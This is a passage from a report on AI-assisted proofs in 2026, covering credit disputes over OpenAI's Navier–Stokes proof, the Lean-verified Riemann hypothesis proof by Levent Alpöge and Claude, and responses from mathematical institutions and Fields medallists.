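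The next day OpenAI went further and told the *New York Times* that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the previous two months to have influenced the system, even through training, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. That period includes the Euler breakthrough in August, but not most of the year's work that led to it. Outsiders cannot check the denial. Buckmaster has said he does not know whether OpenAI used his data and is "not accusing anyone of anything", although he later asked publicly whether it was ethical to use a customer's data to scoop the customer.

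### Four kinds of credit

The people arguing about who solved Navier–Stokes were often talking about different contributions: the idea, the intermediate theorem about the Euler equations, the final proof, and the system that found it.

Hardly anyone disputes that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had the idea of using a force to build a singularity. Fefferman called them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. But the account of previous work in an early version of OpenAI's paper mentioned neither of them. Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) cited three of the paper's references, by number, for a closely related strategy by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. In the early version those numbers referred to other works, so OpenAI had apparently corrected the omission.

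OpenAI recognises that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to prove the Euler theorem with a smooth force. Terence Tao called it "a remarkable achievement" and saw no obstacle in principle to extending their method to Navier–Stokes. If he is right, proving the Euler theorem was a large part of the work needed to prove the Navier–Stokes result. But OpenAI says its agents started from their own Euler proof and never used Buckmaster and Alpöge's theorem.

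The final proof is OpenAI's, and the company says it doesn't intend to claim the prize. Its paper names no individual author, so a reader with a question about a lemma can't tell from the title page who is responsible for it. William McCune avoided this problem in 1997 by signing the Robbins paper himself and crediting his program in the abstract.

How much credit the system deserves depends on what people did. Bubeck first told Alpöge that the model had found the proof "with very little human input". Buckmaster says it emerged during the calls that a team had worked on the problem, had set the model easier problems first, and had used Codex to write the prompt he had been shown. OpenAI confirmed in a statement that its staff chose the easier problems, moved agents between problems and passed ideas from group to group. Bubeck replies that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in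 fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed much to the mathematics. These accounts can both be accurate, because the staff managed the search, much as McCune adjusted EQP's settings between runs, and the agents supplied the argument.

### Lean as a time-stamp

Running the Lean proof can't settle any of these questions. The kernel would accept the same file from OpenAI, from Buckmaster or from someone who had copied it, and the file doesn't show whose idea the agents were following. The day after the announcement, the mathematician Olga Holtz said that Lean verification "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit", or show that the discovery process was fair (quoted in Torres 2026, *No. 025*).

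Lean still affected the race for priority. Mathematicians used to have to write a readable paper before colleagues would believe a claim. With a formal proof, they can claim a theorem first and explain it later. Computational Complexity described this as using Lean as a "time-stamp". Because the Lean check of their Euler paper had finished, Buckmaster and Alpöge were willing to publish it even though Buckmaster was ashamed of it. They held back a fourth result, on a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction, because Lean had not finished checking it.

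Buckmaster had wanted readers to first see a mathematical argument presented in the normal way, not just a formal certificate, as he wrote in his email of 3 September. But competition from OpenAI made it risky to wait.

A proof's time-stamp comes from its publication. The pair verified their Euler proof on 22 August but kept the file private for another two weeks, so outsiders have only their word for that date. If they had published a hash of the file that day, they could have proved later that they already had it, without revealing the argument. The hash would have protected their priority on Euler, but it would not have stopped OpenAI from working on Navier–Stokes.

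### Thom's complaint about soficity

The dispute revived a complaint about one of the ten results OpenAI had announced at the start of August. The result, listed in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, was the first example of a group that is not sofic. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone. It is sofic if shuffles of a finite set can imitate any finite part of it as closely as we like. For example, the whole numbers under addition are sofic. We can represent adding 3 by moving everything in a large circle three places round, and adding 4 by moving everything four places. Doing both moves everything seven places, which represents adding 7. For about 27 years nobody knew whether every group was sofic.

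OpenAI's proof relies on published work by Gábor Kun, of the Rényi Institute in Budapest, and Andreas Thom, of TU Dresden. According to the institute, Kun had shown that the finite networks approximating certain groups split into well-connected pieces called expanders, and he and Thom had then proved a theorem about approximations that consist of a single expander. The model found a way to match the separate pieces and extract one to which the theorem applied, which led to a contradiction for a suitably chosen group.

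Thom and a colleague in Dresden had been discussing this matching problem with ChatGPT for months. After the announcement, Thom asked Bubeck and Mark Sellke, another OpenAI researcher, whether the model had been trained on those conversations or had access to them while it worked. Sellke answered "that did not happen", according to The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?*

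When OpenAI admitted in September that it could not rule out an indirect influence in Buckmaster's case, Thom published the exchange. He argued that Sellke could have been sure only about direct access, and called the unqualified denial "plainly dishonest". Thom had switched off training on his conversations on 29 June, but that setting did not cover what he had written before then. He was surprised that the model had used his and Kun's approach, since most specialists thought methods from quantum games more promising.

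The complaint is Thom's, not Kun's, and he does not claim to have proved that OpenAI used his conversations. The model could have found Kun and Thom's theorems in the literature and recognised the matching problem as the missing step. But the published theorems don't explain how it solved that step, so Thom wants OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts by 10 September. MathWorld also lists a paper on further non-sofic groups that Kun and Thom had already posted in August.

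Other mathematicians had raised a more familiar objection to the same announcement. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University complained that OpenAI was "running roughshod" over earlier work, and said that the sphere-packing result leaned on a paper he wrote in 2016. His complaint is easier to assess than Thom's because anyone can compare two published papers.

### Who has read the proof?

The European Mathematical Society called the Navier–Stokes proof "a milestone in the history of mathematics" but worried that OpenAI had used a model that other researchers could not use. That same week, 25 Fields medallists signed a declaration criticising how AI companies approach mathematics, and the Clay Institute, whose rules require a two-year wait, still listed the problem as unsolved.

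Much of this reaction came before people had studied the argument. Timothy Gowers called the result "symbolically" a big moment but said he had not yet read the paper. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago said mathematicians were still discussing the result's implications. OpenAI put the Lean proof in a public repository, so anyone can run it, but doing so takes far less effort than understanding the 166-page paper.

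OpenAI tried to make the paper readable. It opens with a physical description of the flow, then an 18-page outline, and is more readable than the Euler paper Buckmaster apologised for. But OpenAI released the Navier–Stokes paper without a companion paper by outside mathematicians like the one that accompanied the unit distance result in May.

Tao had described a similar situation on 3 September, five days before the announcement. He did not know of any actual solution and used Navier–Stokes as a hypothetical example. He warned that an AI solution might arrive in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". A famous open problem leads people to develop new methods, and he thought they might lose that incentive without gaining any insight. He later suggested that companies compete to announce new mathematical insights instead of solutions.

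OpenAI changed its approach for later results. On 26 October it published *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which described the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. The experiment covered three new results in mathematics, computer science and physics, but not the Navier–Stokes proof.

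## The Riemann hypothesis is proved in a form few can read, November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website, along with 17 million lines of Lean that proved the Riemann hypothesis. He published no paper explaining the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, although nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* had described the hypothesis as no closer to being solved. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that forecasters still expected a proof around 2035 a week before the announcement.

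### The hypothesis in one line of Lean

The zeta function starts as an infinite sum. For any number s greater than 1,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Leonhard Euler showed that multiplying together 1/(1 − 1/pˢ) for every prime p gives the same answer, so the function carries information about primes. Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where a is the real part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and mathematicians understand these zeros well. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½.

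The real parts of the zeros determine how regularly the primes are spread. There are 78,498 primes up to one million, and a standard formula predicts about 78,628, an error of about 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error for any x above 2,657 is less than √x × ln x / (8π), which is about 550 when x is one million. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would allow much larger errors.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces Mathlib's version. It has six parts, which we can read in order:

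- `def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=` gives a name to the statement that follows, without claiming that it is true.
- `∀ (s : ℂ)` means "for every complex number s".
- `(_ : riemannZeta s = 0)` assumes that s is a zero. The underscore means that the assumption needs no name.
- `(_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))` assumes that no natural number n makes s equal to −2(n + 1). Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so this excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on.
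- `(_ : s ≠ 1)` excludes the point where the zeta function is infinite. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one here, and readers don't have to find out what it is.
- `s.re = 1 / 2` is the conclusion, that the real part of s is ½. With natural numbers, Lean would round 1 / 2 down to 0, but a real part is a real number, so here it means an ordinary half.

The statement would be false without the fourth item, because −2 is a zero. An extra condition that excluded possible counterexamples would be more dangerous than a missing one, because it would make the theorem easier to prove. Anyone who knows the hypothesis can see that this line has no such condition.

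Readers also have to trust Mathlib's definition of `riemannZeta`. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that developed the function's theory in Mathlib and formally stated the hypothesis. The project also included a proof of a classical theorem of Dirichlet about primes, which was a good test of the definitions. This work was done before anyone had a proof of the hypothesis to promote.

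Alpöge's code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These are sums like the zeta function's, except that each term is multiplied by a number from a repeating pattern. Mathlib had no statement of this version, so the release included its own. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page about these statements, explains why they cover only zeros with a real part strictly greater than 0. For instance, keeping only the odd terms of the zeta function gives (1 − 1/2ˢ) × ζ(s). The first factor is zero whenever 2ˢ = 1, which happens at every whole-number multiple of about 9.06i. These zeros have real part 0, so the statements would be false if they included them.

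### OpenAI's October manuscripts

Alpöge's proof began with a result that OpenAI had published six weeks earlier. On 6 October the company released a large collection of AI-written mathematics manuscripts, which it later called "raw research data". Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports 377 results, while Kevin Buzzard counted 722 papers in November. According to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), most of the results came from a single prompt.

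Buzzard called the release a "theorem dump" on the Xena blog. He worried mainly that readers would see Lean code next to a paper and assume that Lean had checked the paper's main theorem. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not even state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard had no reason to think the remaining proofs would fail. But for many of the papers, nobody had yet checked what Lean had confirmed.

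Volunteers started on this work. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists people who reran OpenAI's Lean proofs, compared formal statements with the manuscripts or wrote their own Lean proofs. With hundreds of papers to choose from, they concentrated on the most interesting ones.

The proof that attracted the most attention established a "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", that no zero has a real part above 11/12. The full hypothesis limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to a trillion to roughly a million, ignoring smaller factors, while the weaker version limits it to roughly 100 billion. Even so, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University called the weaker version's implications "staggering", because most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from it. The proof combined well-known ideas, some of which Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had developed,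 and number theorists could explain parts of it within two weeks. Alex Kontorovich wrote a separate Lean proof, and another mathematician used OpenAI's formal version to prove further theorems.

### Who supplied which idea

Alpöge's note includes a timeline that Claude compiled. Mowshowitz describes it as running from OpenAI's announcement on 6 October to the generalised hypothesis on 16 November. The first entry is a "Stepanov determinant". Alpöge had recognised a form of an argument by Sergei Stepanov in one of OpenAI's less prominent results. Stepanov's argument proves an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems.

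Stepanov's method gives an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, if we count a double root twice, a triple root three times and so on. If we can build such a polynomial with a tenfold root at every solution of our equation, then the equation has at most 10 solutions. The method depends on repeated roots, which we detect by differentiating, since a repeated root of a polynomial is also a root of its derivative. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so nobody knew how to use the method on ordinary primes.

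Alpöge says he planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and that he guided the work to a similar situation for the primes. Claude then suggested replacing repeated roots with a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an advanced construction that turns one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. Each lift does roughly the job of repeating a root once more. To deal with primes up to X, Claude proposed using about √X lifts, so primes up to a million would need about 1,000. Alpöge thought this one suggestion would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

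He also wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he had little mastery of some of the mathematics. This gives Claude more credit than a program usually gets, but it also describes an expert who had prepared for this problem since he was a student and chose the direction. The account is Alpöge's own recollection, helped by a summary from Claude, and outsiders can judge it only by the note.

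The last part of the proof is easier to follow. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide by Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the argument into three steps:

1. The chains of theta lifts show that certain weighted sums over primes stay below a ceiling, which grows only slightly faster than √x.
2. A zero with real part 0.7, say, would add a wave to these sums whose height grew like x^0.7. A wave goes up as well as down, so it would eventually break through the ceiling. So no zero has a real part above ½.
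3. Apart from the zeros at −2, −4 and so on, if s is a zero then so is 1 − s. A zero with real part 0.3 would therefore come with another at 0.7, which step 2 has ruled out.

Steps 2 and 3 use well-understood methods. The difficulty is almost entirely in step 1.

Alpöge had also asked Claude for a version in ordinary prose, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. He decided that posting it would be inappropriate and released only the Lean proof.

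### From release to certification

The news spread through a short post by Scott Armstrong, a mathematician in Paris. Armstrong told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a blog on AI and mathematics, that Tristan Buckmaster had texted him about the note, and that he posted it once he knew there was a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT was the first to compile the code, and Simon DeDeo succeeded a few hours later. Sutherland kept a log of his checks that day, with times in UTC:

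| Finished | Check |
|---|---|
| 16:43 | All 175,187 files compile without errors |
| about 18:17 | Lean's own kernel accepts every file |
| 19:05 | nanoda accepts the exported proof, after 28 minutes |
| 21:19 | con-leche accepts the exported proof, after 3 minutes, and confirms the five main statements |
| about 21:55 | lean4lean accepts every file |

Sutherland also confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms and that the Mathlib files it used were identical to the official ones, so nobody had tampered with the definition of `riemannZeta`.

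The checker con-leche was only a few months old. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, started the project that led to it in July, when people were finding bugs in Lean's kernels. Even independently written kernels would all share a flaw in Lean's logic itself. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how he tried to rule out such a flaw by translating Lean into set theory. Each statement becomes a set, and a proof of it becomes a member of that set. A false statement becomes the empty set, so it can have no proof. Breitner's first program justified every step in this way as it went along, and was too slow. The later checker, con-leche, comes with a general proof that it can never accept a false theorem, as long as set theory is consistent.

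On 12 November, eight days before the release, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI. Does the theorem in Lean say the same thing as the one in ordinary language? Does the file compile? Is that theorem what the file really proves? And can we rule out that it exploits a bug in Lean? On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in a joint statement and declared "full confidence" in the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Comparator and con-leche had both matched the theorem to Mathlib's definition. The communities listed Lean's official kernel, con-leche and the related verified checker con-ron, and several independent checkers written in different programming languages. They all read an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with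 them.

The joint statement certified only the Riemann hypothesis, and some checks were still running. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Buzzard was waiting for comparator to finish. It had matched the statements, but on the morning of 22 November it was still running the whole proof through Lean's kernel, which is the slower stage. Maier also reports that the kernel had not finished checking the exported copy, although the joint statement lists it among the checkers that had. The kernel had by then accepted every file separately, so this unfinished check mattered little.

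Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks on the full release, including the generalised hypothesis, and finished on 21 November. Four days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a new version of the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a hundredth of the original length. It proves the same five theorems. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that comparator ran this version through six kernels in five hours on 26 November and accepted it. Sutherland obtained the same result. The answer to Buzzard's last two questions was therefore yes, at least for the shorter proof.

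### Why one day was enough

It took much longer for mathematicians to settle the status of other famous proofs:

| Theorem | Proof released | What settled any remaining doubt | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four colour theorem | 1976 | New proof in 1997, formal proof in 2005 | 21 to 29 years |
| Kepler conjecture | 1998 | Formal proof in 2014 | 16 years |
| Poincaré conjecture | 2002–03 | Detailed accounts by other mathematicians in 2006 | 3 to 4 years |
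| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November 2026 | Checks by several kernels | 1 day |

The dates are only a rough guide, because many people believed the first three theorems well before the doubts were settled. The comparison also favors the newest proof. Most of the 16 years for the Kepler conjecture went into writing the formal proof, whereas Alpöge and Claude had finished theirs before they released it. Even if we count from 6 October, the whole process took less than seven weeks.

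Once the formal proof existed, people could verify it just by reading the statement and running the checkers, without deciding whether to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude. The statement was one line long, and experts had already read it. The checking took only hours because different processors could work on different files at the same time.

The proof called for extra care because, as Maier notes, parts of the code skipped the checks that Lean normally makes before a proof reaches the kernel. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture had skipped them too in July. But this proof also had to pass several other kernels, including some that had themselves been proved correct. Sutherland put the chance that anything was "fishy" at approximately zero.

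An informal proof announced the same day fared differently. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page proof of the generalised hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who wrote it without AI. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had been examining it for months, and it looked promising. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Masullo considers it far from ready. Readers can learn from the manuscript even if it is wrong, but they can't yet rely on its conclusion.

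### Who is explaining the proof?

Mathematicians could use the theorem at once. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those that need only the versions Alpöge proved no longer depend on a conjecture. Maier describes one such result, Robin's inequality, which people have already checked in Lean. Under this inequality, the divisors of any number n above 5,040 add up to less than about 1.781 × n × ln(ln n). The inequality narrowly fails for 5,040 itself, whose divisors add up to 19,344, above the limit of about 19,237.

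Many mathematicians wanted more than this. Radziwiłł, who had been impressed by the quasi-Riemann result, told Quanta Magazine that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the new proof "doesn't answer it at all". He also found "nonsensical statements" in Alpöge's note. OpenAI's quasi-Riemann result was much weaker, but he and his colleagues could follow the argument and see their own methods in it. Torres recounts that Terence Tao ranked three results announced on 20 November by how well people had digested them, and put the Lean-only proof of the Riemann hypothesis last, behind two readable manuscripts about fluids.

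Publishing only the Lean proof did keep Alpöge's readers from mistaking an unchecked written argument for the checked one. Torres describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem does not correspond to the written proof published with it, so a reader could study an argument that Lean had never checked. Anyone who writes out Alpöge's proof will also have to make sure that the written version matches the Lean proof.

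Several people have started making the proof easier to understand. Alpöge intends to learn the parts he doesn't yet understand, write the proof up properly and give talks about it. Sernau and colleagues also produced a more readable Lean version of about 300,000 lines. Naskręcki's guide divides the argument into 14 components and links each to the relevant code.

Rubinstein has come closest to writing an ordinary paper. With help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, he wrote a 164-page draft by 21 November and a 265-page draft a day later. The draft covers only the zeta function and aims at the style of classical number theory. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright, though it works through the simplest case in full. The draft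 therefore explains the end of the argument much better than the difficult first step, which uses Claude's chains of theta lifts.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to extract the ideas from the proof. Alpöge predicted that others would simplify it enormously, and probably very soon. The shorter, 76,000-line version that appeared five days later supports his prediction about length, but as of late November nobody had published a complete explanation that a number theorist could read.

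## Rules and declarations on credit and understanding, 2026

Most of the rules that mathematical institutions had for crediting work assumed that a proof had a named author and a paper. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came with a readable paper but no named author, and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis had no paper. During 2026 these institutions and many mathematicians tried to decide what an AI-assisted proof must include, who may take credit for it and whether a theorem is worth much if nobody can explain it.

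### The Leiden Declaration

About 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and historians met in Leiden in September 2025 to discuss the use of machines in mathematical research. A working group of sixteen (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) spent the next eight months drafting the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* and published it on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it. Nine days after publication, Harris, a member of the working group, counted more than 2,100 signatures in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026).

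The group asks individual mathematicians to:

- include a section in each paper that discloses the language models, proof assistants and other software they used
- take sole responsibility for the paper's correctness and its citations
- search actively for the earlier work behind an AI-assisted result, and admit in the paper if they can't trace it properly
- make refereeing easier by giving precise references and, where practical, a formal proof
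- follow the publisher's rules on AI when they referee, and disclose how they used it

The group asks mathematical societies to lead the writing of rules for publishing, and makes no separate requests to publishers. The rules might require a human description of the main argument, a formal proof or an outside review before submission. The group also asks societies to insist that results appear in refereed publications, since press releases and blog posts can't replace them, and that authors can keep their work out of training data.

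The requests to companies are weaker. The group asks that joint projects between mathematicians and industry meet the same standards as everyone else and leave employees free to criticise company policy. But it acknowledges that mathematicians have no recognised role in companies' decisions.

Neither of the autumn's two major proofs met all these requests. Alpöge did not describe his main argument in a form others could follow. OpenAI did not name anyone who would take responsibility for its proof, and at first failed to credit Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

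The group's request that credit go only to people is hard to follow literally. Alpöge says that Claude suggested the long chain of theta lifts on which his proof depends, and leaving that out would give a false history. An author can use the disclosure section to record what a program contributed without naming it as an author. But the section has to be specific, because "We used an AI model" could mean that the model corrected the spelling or that it found the proof.

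### arXiv and the journals

Mathematicians usually post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before a journal referees them. arXiv has had rules on generative AI since January 2023. Two large publishers adopted theirs the same year: Springer Nature, whose journals include *Inventiones Mathematicae*, and Cambridge University Press, which publishes *Forum of Mathematics, Pi*, where the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture appeared. Their rules are close to the Leiden requests:

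| | Can AI be an author? | What must authors disclose? | Who is responsible for errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden Declaration | No | All automated tools | The human authors |
| arXiv | No | Significant use, by the standards of the field | Each author, for the whole paper |
| Springer Nature | No | Any use beyond copy-editing | The human authors |
| Cambridge University Press | No | Any use, as with other software | The human authors |

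The publishers exclude AI from authorship because a program can't be held accountable for mistakes, an objection that also counted against Zeilberger's computer, Shalosh B. Ekhad. They wrote these rules when language models were much better at polishing prose than at proving theorems. The older *Annals* policy on computer-assisted proofs was likewise designed for programs that check cases in a human argument.

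All four sets of rules allow people to take responsibility for a proof they don't understand. Acuaviva and Acuaviva would instead require authors to understand a result well enough to explain, defend and correct it. Alpöge could not yet sign a full account of his own proof under that standard.

arXiv's more urgent problem was the number of papers. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that it received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The earlier doubling, from 9,869, had taken eight years. Since 1 October 2026 each person may submit only two papers a month, and 闻乐 (2026), of the Chinese outlet QbitAI, notes that a rejected paper still counts towards the limit. At that rate, one person would need 30 years to submit the 722 papers that OpenAI released five days later.

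Boboris calls the limit a stopgap. It should discourage people from splitting one piece of work into several thin papers, but it treats honest and dishonest authors alike and gives nobody a reason to disclose AI help. Journal editors are also receiving more AI-written proofs than they can vet, according to Scientific American.

### The Clay prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute wrote the rules for its $1 million prizes with human authors in mind. A solution must appear in a suitable outlet, normally a refereed journal with a worldwide reputation. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept the solution. If it depends crucially on ideas someone else published earlier, the institute may recognise that work in the prize citation or include its author in the award.

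The institute has awarded the prize only once, and it applied the publication rule flexibly. It awarded Perelman the prize in 2010 for proving the Poincaré conjecture, although he never published the proof in a journal. He declined it, partly because he thought Richard Hamilton, whose methods he had built on, had contributed just as much.

The institute could consider the Navier–Stokes proof from September 2028 if it accepted OpenAI's website as a suitable outlet, although the company doesn't intend to claim the prize. The clause about earlier work seems to fit Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who had published the strategy. It fits Buckmaster and Alpöge less well, because OpenAI denies using their Euler proof, which appeared only hours before OpenAI's announcement. It is also unclear whether anyone could receive a share of a prize that had no main winner.

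For the Riemann hypothesis, the two-year period may not have started, because Alpöge has not yet published a paper. The clause about earlier work is also hard to apply here, because his route to the proof began with an argument he recognised in one of OpenAI's October manuscripts, and that argument's author may be a language model.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (11 September 2026) stated that the problem had "apparently been settled" and called the institute's process "deliberately unhurried". The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) called the announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis a moment of "enormous historic significance", but described "the required state of rigorous human understanding" as still to come. The institute acknowledged that its rules date from a time when formal verification was much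 less developed, and wrote that the principles behind them concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

The institute has now made clear that it expects acceptance to come from understanding, so approval by several kernels will not be enough. Before this statement, someone could have argued that mathematicians had generally accepted the Riemann proof within a day, since hardly anyone doubted it. The standard is older than AI proofs, as mathematicians accepted Perelman's proof only after others had worked out its details.

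The statement doesn't settle whether an AI-assisted proof can win. The institute doesn't explain how Claude's share of the work would affect Alpöge's claim, or how many people must understand the proof and how well. Someone else, perhaps Rubinstein or Sernau's team at Anthropic, may be the first to publish a readable account. The institute would then have to decide whether the prize belongs to the person who obtained the proof, the people who made it understandable, or both.

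### Is solving problems only a means to understanding?

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Peter Scholze and Pierre Deligne, published a declaration. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, reproduced the text and regretted that the signatories, unlike the Leiden group, had not had time to consult other mathematicians. Tao's signature marked a change, since he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier, as Howlett (2026) notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*.

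The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, because nobody could solve one without it. Other mathematicians then studied the solution, simplified it and taught it, until it reached the textbooks. Solving problems was therefore "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. AI companies now pursue solutions for their own sake and announce them too quickly for anyone to write them up properly or cite earlier work. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false answers in bulk "could destroy fertile ground", because people would no longer develop new ideas on the way to a solution.

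This extends what Thurston wrote about the four colour theorem. But Thurston was defending the value of understanding when there were only a few unread proofs, while the medallists expect such proofs to appear faster than anyone can absorb them.

More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September. *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), on the AI and mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts, contains two objections. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed that understanding matters more than results, but pointed out that universities and journals had rewarded results for decades. He found it strange to build such a system "and then blame machines for becoming extraordinarily efficient" at what it rewards. He thought the medallists had wasted a chance to demand reform. Their declaration calls for urgent action but contains no specific proposals like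 those from Leiden.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind objected that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they don't fully understand, so formally verified machine proofs give them more to build on. He works for one of the companies involved, but his observation is accurate. Voevodsky's colleagues used his lemmas without checking them, but they could ask him to explain, and nobody can yet explain all of Alpöge's proof.

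Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics faced a crisis but did not sign the medallists' letter. His main reason, given in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), was that mathematicians want different things. Some solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. He belongs to the second group and did not want to tell its members that their attitude was wrong. He also disclosed that OpenAI gives him free and sometimes early access to its models but has never paid him.

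Gowers's point about temperament is fair, but AI is no less of a threat to people like him, who value understanding as a way to solve problems. They lose that reason to pursue it once a machine can solve the problems without help, while people who value understanding for its own sake can still pursue it. Gowers seems aware of this, since he calls the range of attitudes a good thing "up to now".

Daniel Litt, who had checked OpenAI's unit distance proof in May, goes further than Gowers in *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026). He sees no consensus about the goals of mathematics. He argues that proving theorems can't be the goal, because a computer could apply the rules of logic to the axioms forever and produce true statements that nobody cared about. That shows only that most theorems are worthless, so he also imagines a much better machine, which picks interesting questions and explains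 its answers beautifully. He thinks mathematicians would still have work to do, because the explanations alone would not give anyone understanding. People would have to learn the mathematics, discuss it and teach it.

Litt also disagrees with the medallists about the cause of the trouble. He thinks the basic issue is the technology, and that mathematicians need a plan that will work however the companies behave. This seems right, though incomplete. Better citations and slower announcements would have prevented much of the September dispute, but they would not have ensured that proofs brought understanding.

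### Does an unexplained proof do harm?

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026), a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, recalls adding what he considers his best theorem to the last slide of a conference talk, before language models could prove theorems. He had no time to write out the proof and hoped that a younger mathematician would. He later realised that by claiming the result he had "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up". An AI company that publishes a bare formal proof may remove the same incentive. Thurston's early work on foliations had a similar effect on a whole field.

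The best-known AI results have not followed this pattern. Mathematicians published explanations of the Jacobian counterexample within days, and Rubinstein began writing up the Riemann proof almost at once. They could expect an audience because the problems were famous. Few people would notice an explanation of a minor lemma, as Bessis found with his slide. Mathematicians are therefore more likely to explain an unexplained proof when the theorem is famous, while unexplained proofs of ordinary theorems may discourage people from working on those theorems at all.

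Some mathematicians also find explaining less attractive than discovering. Gualtieri (2026), in *Mathematics and the LLM*, a letter for the *Notices* of the American Mathematical Society, argues that the subject should not shrink to "finding post hoc applications and explanations of this digital exhaust", because mathematicians also develop concepts, choose questions and train students. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, similarly urges mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to mathematics rather than ask what will happen to it.

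Would solved problems still teach people anything? A story in Gowers's post suggests that they would. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes, not knowing that Euler had done so more than 200 years earlier. He wrote out the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, and so on:

- Cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- First differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- Second differences: 12, 18, 24
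- Third differences: 6, 6

The last row is constant. He found that fourth powers reach a constant row after four steps, fifth powers after five, and so on. None of this proved Fermat's theorem, but he understood polynomials better when he met them later. Gowers tells the story to support the medallists' claim that people learn from problems they fail to solve. The story also shows that they can learn from problems someone else has already solved.

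András Juhász of Oxford draws a similar distinction in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but not to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. This is a good answer to the fear that AI will use up the problems people learn from, but it doesn't help a doctoral student whose thesis problem a model has just solved, because the student needs a new result as well as an education.

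### Who would admit to using AI?

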